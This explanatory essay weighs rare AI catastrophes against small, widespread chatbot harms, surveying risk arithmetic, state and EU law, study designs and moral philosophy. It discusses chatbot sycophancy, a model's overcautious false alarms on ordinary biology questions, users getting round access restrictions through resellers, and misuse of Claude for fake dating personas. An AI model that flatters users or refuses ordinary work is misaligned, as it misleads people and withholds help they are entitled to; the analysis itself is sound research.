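Companies may not be able to wait and learn from the first catastrophe. Flying became safer partly because investigators studied each crash, but if nobody took precautions until after the first AI-assisted epidemic, a million people could die in it. Companies have to learn from less direct evidence, such as laboratory trials and failed attempts at misuse.

Some small effects can be as hard to reverse as a catastrophe. A person who cuts off a sister on a chatbot's advice may never make up with her, even if the company fixes the next model. Small harms can also go unnoticed for years, which makes being able to reverse them much less useful.

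### The case for putting small effects first

Ordinary chatbot conversations already affect people, while a chatbot-assisted epidemic is still hypothetical. A company that works only on preventing such an epidemic accepts harm to its current users in exchange for protection that may never be needed.

The size of the small effects is uncertain too, which weakens this argument. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across a population. It still recommends legislation, partly because regulators who waited for conclusive evidence about social media acted too late. The argument for precautions against catastrophes is very similar. One difference is that a company can run an experiment to find out whether a default harms its users, which it can't do with an epidemic.

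A more serious worry is that tiny, made-up probabilities can justify almost anything. Suppose someone proposes a rule that takes 19 seconds a week from every user, believing it would lower the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent an expected 800 deaths a year, which slightly outweighs the lost time. Someone else could claim that the same rule slows vaccine research and raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. Nobody could test either claim. The method supports adopting the rule and rejecting it equally well, so it gives no reason to do either.

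A probability deserves more weight when evidence could change it. A claimed reduction of 1 in 10 million with no such evidence behind it shouldn't outweigh a harm that someone has measured. The estimates for biology are uncertain, but they range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and Righetti built his from steps that other people can dispute one at a time. Laboratory trials can test how many novices succeed, and police records offer some evidence of how often plots fail.

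### Separate rules for separate subjects

A company can often address both rare catastrophes and small, widespread effects. Few people ask how to grow viruses, so it can be strict about that subject without slowing down everyone who wants a recipe or help with a cover letter.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 users asks something in a dangerous area each week, and a strict rule delays each of them by ten minutes. Across a billion users, that adds up to about 990 years of delay a year, or 25 lifetimes. To make up for this, the rule must lower the yearly probability of a million deaths by 1 in 40,000, compared with 1 in 2,400 for the check that delays everyone. A company can therefore justify acting on a much smaller risk if it delays only the few conversations where the risk arises.

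A company can change how readily its chatbot sides with people in their quarrels without making it easier to build a weapon. Anthropic follows this approach with the classifiers on its Fable models.

Work on rare catastrophes still competes with work on small effects for staff and testing time. A safety team that spends a month on virus questions can't spend that month on sycophancy, and either problem can delay a launch. But this is a budget constraint, which the company can often ease by hiring more people.

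### Where the separation fails

Separate rules work only if the software can identify which conversations belong to the dangerous subject. In biology, that subject overlaps with ordinary science, which helps explain Fable 5's many false alarms at launch. The news site Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion (a misfolded protein that can cause brain disease) was without switching to a weaker model.

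Better software can solve much of that problem, since asking what a prion is differs from asking how to make one. It can't help when the same request could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity that the company linked to state institutions in adversarial countries. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have contributed to weapons.

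Anthropic concluded that its classifiers protect the subjects they were built for and push some users toward weaker models. But they did little to hinder other research, because they target help that would let novices make known weapons, not experts' work on new compounds. The company believes no classifier can reliably identify a user's intentions in highly technical work, because the same research can lead to a medicine or a poison. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic chose caution when it couldn't tell which purpose the research served.

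Anthropic therefore wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, such as the verified life scientists who already have wider access. That requires knowing who is using an account, but the researchers Anthropic was worried about routinely got around its restrictions through resellers that pass along requests from many customers.

Computer security is harder to separate from ordinary work because checking a program for weaknesses is a routine part of writing it, and a programmer and a thief may make the same request. When programming makes up a large share of a model's use, as it does for Claude, a strict rule about security affects much of what people do with the model. Its burden is then closer to that of the ten-second check than to that of a rule about viruses.

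Misuse can also look like ordinary conversation. Anthropic found that an app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on a network of dating apps. These fake people sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them, believing they were human. The instructions looked like those of a normal role-playing service, and nobody could have seen the deception from a single conversation, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. A strict rule for dangerous subjects would have missed it, while restricting all role-playing would have affected many harmless users.

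### What companies treat as a reason to stop a launch

Until 2025, OpenAI treated the two kinds of harm very differently. After withdrawing a sycophantic update, it explained that the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered "direct harms performed by a malicious user." It also tested its most advanced models for severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block a release.

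OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block future launches, even if the only evidence was the impression of expert testers. This was a considerable change, but OpenAI didn't specify how much small harm would be too much. Its framework for catastrophic risks does have such a figure, which Righetti puts at $100 billion for "severe harm". He estimates that AI would reach that level by crossing his two thresholds. A default that cost each of a billion users $100 a year would do the same total damage in a year.

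### What the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident." The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

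The single-incident condition excludes almost all the harm a default does gradually. If a chatbot's bad health advice killed 1,000 people a year, one at a time, the advice would not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition. A default that cost each of a billion users two dollars would not count either, although the total would be twice the law's limit.

The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, since repeating it would give little extra help.

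New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition as California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment lowered the limit from 100 people to 50 but added the single-incident condition. The law therefore covers smaller disasters than the original bill did, but not individual harms that accumulate gradually.

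It makes sense to count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from an incident. An incident, unlike a slight rise in loneliness across a country, has a date and a cause that investigators can look into, so New York can require a company to report one within 72 hours. Without a limit like this, almost any widely used product could count as a catastrophic risk.

Other state laws deal with some of the harms that this leaves out. JCOTS counted 16 states that passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, overwhelmingly aimed at emotional risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusions. Many of these harms are grave but affect few people. But JCOTS also recommends regulating design features rather than content. Its list of risky features includes sycophancy and prolonging conversations, and a rule about those features would be a population strategy.

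The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring companies to assess harm spread thinly over many people. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by how many people a model reaches. The definition includes foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole that can spread at scale, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

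A voluntary code that companies can follow to comply lists four risks to assess in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to sycophancy, but the code covers deliberate attempts to distort what people believe or do. A chatbot that flatters everyone because users gave flattering replies a thumbs-up might not qualify. If it doesn't, the company would have to decide for itself whether the total harm was large enough to count as a systemic risk.

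## How could the effect on a whole population be estimated?

To estimate the total harm a default does, a company has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened with a different default. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so every method uses another group of people, or another period, as a substitute. The methods below are listed roughly from the most trustworthy substitute to the least.

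### Randomized holdouts

The best way to estimate the effect is to keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on the old default while everyone else gets the new one. Because the choice is random, the two groups should differ only in which default they get. The company needs enough users and a way to measure the outcome in both groups, and it must keep the holdout on the old default for months.

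Facebook ran a large experiment of this kind on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. About 60 million adult users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. According to public voting records, people who saw the message with pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

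Even this experiment's estimate was imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which here was the people who saw no message. The researchers could match only about a tenth of users to voting records, which would leave roughly 60,000 people in that group.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through the close friends of people who saw it. Nearly everyone in the control group had friends who saw the message, so simply comparing the two groups would have missed the votes gained through friends, which were more than four-fifths of the total. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

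A chatbot's effects could spread in the same way. If the chatbot convinces a woman that she is right, she may argue with a husband who is in the holdout. Researchers can measure such spillovers by randomizing twice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) did this in a hospital trial, which randomly assigned 117 of 179 doctors to an exposed group and then randomly gave a chatbot to some of those doctors' patients. Comparing the exposed doctors' patients who had no chatbot with the patients of the other 62 doctors can show whether the chatbot changed how doctors treated even patients who didn't have it.

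Companies already run randomized tests on chatbots, but mostly to see whether people keep using them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports week-long tests of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of eight new models increased engagement, by as much as 19.4 percent on one measure. The tests weren't designed to measure whether users were better off.

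*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a test of a deployed assistant that tracked both return visits and signs of a positive life change. The new version raised the share of users who came back within a week by 2.6 percentage points. Signs of a positive life change appeared in 1.63 percent of the sampled conversations, compared with 1.48 percent for the old version. With about 4,000 conversations in each group, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of nearly half in how often such signs appear. A company can therefore learn quickly that people come back more often without knowing whether that is good for them.

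### The dispute over Facebook's emotion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes Facebook's best-known experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company hid some of their friends' posts from 689,003 users. It hid posts containing positive words from some users and posts containing negative words from others. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

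People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and one more negative word per 2,500. The paper reports the smaller of these effects as 0.001 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.01. Either would be far too small for anyone to notice. Kramer and his colleagues argued that even an effect of 0.001 would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. But they measured the words people used, and people can write more negative posts without feeling worse.

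The paper caused an outcry. Facebook's users hadn't agreed to the experiment except by accepting the company's general data policy, which the paper treated as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules for research on people didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that a private company didn't have to follow the federal rules on consent, but considered it "a matter of concern" that people may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. Users hadn't known that the 2010 voting message was an experiment either, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Facebook Experiment Increased Real-World Election Turnout*.

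In Facebook's defense, the company was constantly changing what people saw anyway. If it had hidden the same posts from everyone, without a control group, it would have affected far more people and learned less. But that doesn't excuse its failure to ask people before testing whether their moods would get worse.

*6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, notes that the criticism may have encouraged Facebook to set up an ethics review. It also relays the worry that, in response, companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. If chatbot companies do the same, some of the best evidence on defaults may already exist inside those companies, where outsiders can't read it.

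### How large a trial has to be

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power with a two-sided 5 percent test, which means that if there were no effect, chance would produce a "significant" result in either direction only 5 percent of the time. If an outcome happens to a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is about

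n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The table applies the formula to outcomes with different base rates:

| Base rate per year | People per group to detect a 10% rise | People per group to detect a 1% rise | Extra cases a year among a billion users from a 1% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
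| 10 in 100,000 | 16 million | 1.6 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million | 160 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 15,000 | 1.4 million | 1 million |

If a default in a chatbot with a billion users raised the yearly rate of a fatal outcome from 10 to 10.1 per 100,000, it would kill 1,000 more people a year. A year-long trial that gave half the users that default and half another would have only about a 35 percent chance of detecting the difference. Running the trial for just over three years would raise that to 80 percent, but the company would probably replace the model several times before then.

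The largest companies have enough users to detect a 10 percent rise. With a billion users, a holdout of 1 percent would be enough, because the rest make up such a large comparison group. But the company would also need to know what happened to all of them, and it doesn't. People don't usually tell a chatbot that they have been in the hospital, and a user who dies just stops sending messages.

A company could instead measure something more common, such as severe symptoms on a questionnaire, and assume that the rare outcome rises and falls with it. This makes the trial feasible, but the added assumption could be wrong, since a default might make many people slightly more anxious without putting anyone in the hospital.

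### Staggered rollouts

If a company won't keep a long-term holdout, it can release a new default in some countries before others. Researchers then measure how much an outcome changed in the early countries and subtract how much it changed in the countries that don't have the default yet, a method called difference-in-differences. If calls to crisis lines rose 6 percent in the early countries and 4 percent in the others, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if calls would have risen by the same percentage in both groups without the new default.

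The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects. It found that AI generated more than half of the petitions created by users with access to the tool, and that the tool changed the petitions without changing their results.

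With only four countries, anything else that happened in Australia during those weeks could distort such a comparison. Rare outcomes make the comparison even harder. If the early countries had 100 million users, an outcome with a base rate of 10 per 100,000 a year would occur about 2,100 times in eleven weeks, and chance alone could change that count by about 4 percent either way. School terms, holidays and the weather could change it further.

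A company could solve much of this problem by randomly choosing which of several hundred cities get a change first. But it would have to release the change slowly enough for the outcome to appear in those cities before the others get it. OpenAI's sycophantic update, by contrast, reached everyone in about a day.

### Model updates

When an update reaches everybody at once, researchers can project the pre-update trend forward and treat any sudden departure from it as the update's effect.

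*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of 30 occasions when a company changed or shut down an AI that people used for companionship. It analyzes Reddit posts, using other Reddit communities to control for wider trends. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change or shutdown.

The result doesn't show what a typical update does. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so they were bound to find some distress. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, and upset people may post more. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), which compares reviews of Character.AI across versions of the app, has a similar weakness because it doesn't follow the same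 people from one version to the next.

Do and colleagues' study also points to a problem with comparing users before and after a default changes. Some users grieved when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. A new default could distress people in its first week because they were used to the old one, even if it was better for them in the long run. Randomly assigning new users to one default or the other would avoid this problem, since none of them would be used to either.

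The effects of a short-lived update are hard to measure because few cases occur while it is in place. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and the sycophantic update was fully in place for four days or so. Among that many users, an outcome that affects 10 in 100,000 people a year would occur about 550 times in that period. A 10 percent rise would add 55 cases, which might just be distinguishable from chance variation if someone had a record of every case. A 1 percent rise would add five or six cases and would be undetectable.

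Researchers also have to know when a default changed, because people outside the company can't use an unannounced update as a natural experiment. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes questions for auditing companies, including whether they disclose which model the chatbot runs on and whether their published list of changes covers the chatbot's behavior.

### Outages and bans

Sometimes a chatbot becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to its users. Italy banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023 over data privacy, and the ban ended four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub became less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but the effect didn't last. *Beyond Code* (2025) used both the start and the end of the ban to study programmers' productivity, learning and knowledge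 sharing.

Outages offer one way to estimate ChatGPT's effect on students. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) measured how many seconds of ChatGPT outage fell between a student's first and last attempts at a programming question. Students can't cause an outage, so if those who lose access do better or worse than those who don't, losing ChatGPT is a likely reason. This reasoning holds only if outages affect students in no other way. The comparison could also mislead if ChatGPT tends to fail when many people are using it, such as during exam season.

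Unlike a holdout, a ban affects a whole country, so it also captures effects that spread from users to other people. But it is even worse at detecting rare harms. If five million Italians had been using ChatGPT, an outcome with a base rate of 10 per 100,000 a year would have occurred among them about 38 times in four weeks.

Bans and outages measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, so they can't separate the effect of its sycophancy from the effect of its help with homework. People who lose one chatbot can now open another, which makes each new outage less informative.

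### Cohorts linked to health records

In a cohort study, researchers only record how people use chatbots and what happens to their health, so the company doesn't have to change anything. Ideally, the health data come from medical records, which include events that people forget or prefer not to report.

Nobody seems to have estimated this effect on a large scale. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that connects AI use to health outcomes. They outline a year-long study of teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no history of depression. Researchers would track the teenagers' chatbot use through questionnaires and app records and see who became depressed.

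The existing studies are smaller and rely on self-reported well-being. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 439 people twice, and 108 of them had stopped using their chatbot by the second survey. The direct association between intensity of chatbot use and well-being was significant only when those 108 people were excluded. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, only 237 of 1,131 users shared their chat histories. The researchers corrected for the possibility that these people were unusual, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people decline to share.

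If a cohort did produce a trustworthy relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else, researchers could use it to calculate the population attributable fraction. This is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. If e is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk, then

population attributable fraction = e(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + e(RR − 1)].

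Suppose 30 percent of users get a lot of flattery from their chatbot and this raises their risk of some serious outcome by 5 percent. The fraction of all cases caused by flattery is then 0.015 ÷ 1.015, or about 1.5 percent. If a billion users had 100,000 cases a year, flattery would account for nearly 1,500 of them.

A company is more likely to reduce an exposure than to eliminate it. If a new default lowered the exposed share from 30 to 20 percent, it would prevent about 0.5 percent of cases, or 500 a year. The formula also can't be used if the chatbot flatters everyone equally, because there is no unexposed group, as in Rose's example of a country where everybody smokes.

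A relative risk of 1.05 is very hard to trust because of confounding, which occurs when some other characteristic of the exposed people affects their risk. Imagine that flattery is harmless, but that loneliness doubles the risk of the outcome and lonely people seek out more flattery. If 26 percent of heavily flattered users are lonely, compared with 20 percent of the others, then

apparent relative risk = (0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 1) ÷ (0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 1) = 1.26 ÷ 1.20 = 1.05.

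A six-point difference in loneliness between the groups would produce the whole effect. If the heavily flattered users were less lonely by the same margin, the difference would hide a real relative risk of 1.05. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they measure it, but questionnaires measure it imperfectly, and researchers would also have to adjust for sleep, illness, unemployment and anything else that affects the outcome. A larger cohort would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

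It was much easier to show that smoking causes lung cancer. Early studies found that smokers had 9 to 30 times the risk of nonsmokers (Tempest-Walters, 2026, *Toward AI epidemiology*). For a hidden characteristic to produce even a ninefold difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and raise the risk at least ninefold, and it is hard to imagine what that could be.

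Tempest-Walters points out that researchers couldn't reliably connect cholesterol to heart disease until more than 500 laboratories measured it the same way. Companies have no shared measure of sycophancy. If each uses its own classifier, a study that combines their data might find differences between classifiers instead of differences between chatbots.

### Extrapolation from small trials

Randomization makes comparisons within a small trial reliable, often more so than comparisons within a cohort of millions. Applying the trial's result to the whole population is less reliable.

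Zhao and colleagues ran a trial without a company's help by using a browser extension to block 36 AI services. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but blocking AI reduced loneliness by only about 0.1. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than planned, though the true effect could still be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate. The difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again.

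About 26 percent of the control group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the people who gave up AI for two weeks. If the lonelier members of one group were more likely to drop out, that could create a difference between the groups or hide one. An analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results, but it could adjust only for characteristics the researchers had measured.

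The participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably excluded the people who depended on it most. Only a few hundred people gave it up, and they could turn to friends and colleagues who were still using it. The effect might be different if everyone gave it up at once.

To get from loneliness to a count of serious illnesses, a researcher also has to assume how long the effect lasts, how much it differs for people outside the trial, and how strongly loneliness affects health. If each assumption could be off by a factor of three, the estimate could be off by a factor of 27 when all the errors point in the same direction, or about 7 when they are independent. With independent errors, an estimate of 1,000 cases might mean anything from about 150 to 7,000. That range is still useful if the alternative is to assume zero cases, but it can't settle a close decision.

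### Why chatbots are an awkward exposure to study

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between the smoke in a city's air and the amount each resident breathes in. Personal AI exposure comes from choosing to use AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient AI exposure reaches people whether they use AI or not. A man who has never used a chatbot may have a doctor who relies on AI, an insurer that uses it to judge his claims, and a news feed arranged by an algorithm.

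Chatbots can also affect people who don't use them. If chatbots make users quicker to take offense, the users' friends and relatives suffer too, so a comparison between users and nonusers will underestimate the harm. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), which examined whether ChatGPT has changed the way people speak, compared words instead of people. It used words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids to predict how often people would have said the words it favors without ChatGPT's influence. This method fails if ChatGPT has changed all language a little, as the paper acknowledges.

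The exposure also changes while researchers are studying it. Someone who reports using ChatGPT every day in January and again in December may have used two or three different models, each of which adapts its replies to the person. By the time researchers published the results of a five-year cohort study, the defaults they had studied would no longer be in use. Recording the dates and model versions would at least let researchers separate the effects of different defaults.

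Chat records cover only people who use chatbots. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73 percent of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of people with a college degree. Education also affects health, so a study based on chat records could easily get the overall effect wrong. People who stop using a chatbot because it harmed them also disappear from its records.

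Companies also control the data needed to study their products. Governments require drug makers to keep reporting on a medicine's safety after it goes on sale, which gives outside researchers data to study. Parikh and colleagues want similar rules for AI, with mandatory data sharing, independent audits, and registries of who has been exposed to what. They also want privacy protections, which any study linking people's conversations to their medical records would need.

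### Compared with what?

A well-designed study can still give a misleading answer if it uses the wrong comparison. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the choice of counterfactual can turn a harmful effect into a beneficial one. His clearest example is an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 and talking to a stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. The chatbot looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. It might look harmful compared with an evening with a close friend, which the experiment didn't test.

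Tappin makes the same point about Cheng and colleagues' research on quarrels. The human responses used to judge the chatbots' agreeableness came largely from advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, not from the friends and spouses people would probably talk to instead of a chatbot. The research therefore can't show that people would be better off without chatbots.

The measured benefit of a treatment depends on what it is compared with. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for mental health care, patients who used it for four weeks improved more than patients on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may make people feel worse, so the trial could have overstated the benefit. For someone who would otherwise wait months for a therapist, though, a waiting list is the right comparison.

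To estimate how chatbots affect society, researchers should compare chatbot use with what people would have done without chatbots, which may differ for each person and is mostly unknown. Tappin wants researchers to find out through time diaries, surveys and experiments in which people stop using chatbots. These alternatives will also change as chatbots spread, because the friends people would have called may be busy using chatbots themselves.

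A company choosing between two defaults has an easier problem because its users will have a chatbot either way, so it only needs to compare the two defaults. It can learn which one is better for people without knowing whether they would be better off without a chatbot.

### A study plan for one default

Suppose a company is considering changing how its chatbot responds when a user describes a serious quarrel with a partner, relative or friend. The chatbot now gives its opinion right away. Under the new default, it would first ask how the other person sees the matter. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, and a pilot study would have to check them.

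A company could randomly assign users to the current default or the new one, keeping the model and later updates the same for both groups. To measure spillovers to people who keep the old default, it could give the new one to 90 percent of participants in a random half of 200 cities and to 10 percent in the other half. If people with the old default fare better in cities where most others have the new one, the change is probably helping people who never received it, although 200 cities would allow only a rough estimate.

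To measure the outcome, researchers survey users six months after the quarrel and ask whether they are still in contact with the other person. Regret would be a misleading measure, because a chatbot that convinces users they were right could reduce their regret while making the outcome worse. The researchers also ask whether users are afraid of the other person, since keeping users in touch with someone who mistreats them would be harmful.

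Suppose 10 percent of users lose contact under the current default, and the company wants to detect a fall to 9.5 percent. It needs about 55,000 completed surveys per group, with equal numbers from the two groups in each city. If half respond, the company must enroll 110,000 people per group. All of them are adults who have agreed to tests of the chatbot's behavior and can leave at any time. An ethics board outside the company approves the study. People who agree may differ from other users, so the company should also publish how participants compare with other users in age, language and amount of use.

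**Duration.** Enrollment takes three months and each person's follow-up takes six, so the study lasts nine months.

An independent board checks the main result once, when half of the surveys are in, and stops the study if the difference is more than 2.8 standard errors in either direction. This threshold is high because testing twice at the usual 5 percent level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 8 percent. At the end of the study, the difference must exceed 1.98 standard errors to count as statistically significant.

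The board also checks every week for unsafe replies in conversations about violence or suicide, and stops the study if they are clearly more common with the new default, whatever the effect on quarrels. *SAGE* (2026) describes a precedent from live tests on a mental health chatbot. Users returned to one version at an acceptable rate, but it was about five times as sycophantic as the version it was tested against, so the rules excluded it.

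At a base rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, each group of 110,000 would have only five or six suicides over six months. That is too few to show whether the new default affects suicides, and the weekly checks are only a partial substitute.

The company commits in advance to publishing the result. If the study found no difference at all, the 95 percent interval would still run from 0.35 percentage points worse to 0.35 points better. If 100 million users a year discuss a serious quarrel, an effect within that interval could mean up to 350,000 relationships lost or saved each year.

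## Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones, and who may decide?

If a default makes life slightly easier for almost everyone but kills a few people, a company deciding whether to adopt it has to judge whether the small benefits can justify the deaths. It would have to make that judgment even if it could estimate the default's effects perfectly.

Suppose a chatbot asks a safety question whenever someone mentions taking medicine, such as whether they have taken anything else that day. Most users find the question a nuisance. Dropping it by default would spare each of a billion users about two minutes of annoyance a year, but ten more people a year would die from dangerous combinations of drugs. (These numbers are illustrative.)

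The argument for dropping the question has three premises:

1. An effect can matter morally even if it is tiny.
2. Tiny effects on different people add up.
3. A large enough total of tiny effects can outweigh a death.

### Can an effect be too small to matter?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called it "a very serious mistake" to ignore effects that nobody can notice. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they leave the victim in severe pain. The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called these men the Harmless Torturers and argued that each acts just as wrongly as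 he did before.

The main reply is that a pain can't get worse, or better, by an amount that nobody could notice. Parfit answered with an example. A thousand thirsty, wounded men lie in a desert, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose the cart already holds enough for a tenth of a pint each, and that the men couldn't notice a thousandth more. If relief that nobody notices isn't relief, the next pint doesn't ease their thirst, and neither does any pint after it. After 900 more pints, each man would get a full pint but no more relief than a tenth of a pint would have given him, which is absurd.

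If no single pint relieves any thirst and the pints relieve it only together, then acts that individually make nobody's pain worse can also make it much worse together. Parfit concluded that such acts can be wrong whether or not each one has an effect by itself.

A company that sets a default acts alone, so it can't be part of a group that does harm together. Parfit also considered a lone torturer who turns each switch once on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people disagreed, so he preferred to base his argument on what groups do together. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, he decided that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. If that is right, the Harmless Torturers act wrongly because of what each of them does, and the lone torturer acts wrongly too.

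*Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raises the same issue about the many people who suffered slight, allegedly imperceptible effects from the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak.

The worst effects of a default count as harms on either side of this dispute. A patient may never learn that a dose of radiation years earlier caused their cancer, but they notice the cancer. Likewise, the people in the earlier illustration's 120,000 lasting rifts know they have lost someone, even if they never suspect the chatbot.

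The annoyance in the medicine example is also noticeable, though slight. Parfit thought slight effects counted too. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand people by two seconds each, and if most commuters dismiss such delays as trivial, everyone gets to work late. But this example compares time with time, so it doesn't show that annoyance can outweigh a death.

### Can enough annoyance outweigh a death?

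In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that enough headaches are worse than a death. Hardly anyone thinks that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of mild headaches. He makes the same kind of comparison between sprained ankles and a broken ankle, and continues through increasingly severe injuries, ending with the claim that enough mutilations are worse than one death. If every comparison is right, and "worse than" carries over from each to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than one death.

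An opponent could avoid this conclusion by claiming that at some step in the chain, most likely at death, no number of the next lesser harm can outweigh the graver one. Norcross finds that hard to believe, because it would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. An opponent could also deny that "worse than" is transitive, but Norcross considers that even less plausible.

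The chain also has to get from death to headaches in a finite number of steps. If each harm were only half as far above some level of badness as the one before, the chain could go on forever without reaching that level. Real injuries probably don't follow this pattern, but the claim that enough slightly lesser harms can always outweigh a greater one doesn't rule it out.

Norcross also notes that people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls it dubious to compare this with killing someone to prevent headaches, and argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption.

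Accepting all three premises doesn't settle the medicine example, because the company still has to judge how bad the annoyance is. By the earlier break-even method, the annoyance uses up about as much time as 95 deaths would take away, so dropping the question is right only if a minute of annoyance is at least a tenth as bad as losing a minute of life. A brief nuisance probably isn't that bad, so someone who agrees with Norcross might well keep the question, but they would have to drop it if it annoyed people enough.

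### The refusal to add

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the best-known example from Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or they can wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him now, however many people are watching. Bertram, writing during a World Cup, doubted that this conviction was commonly held.

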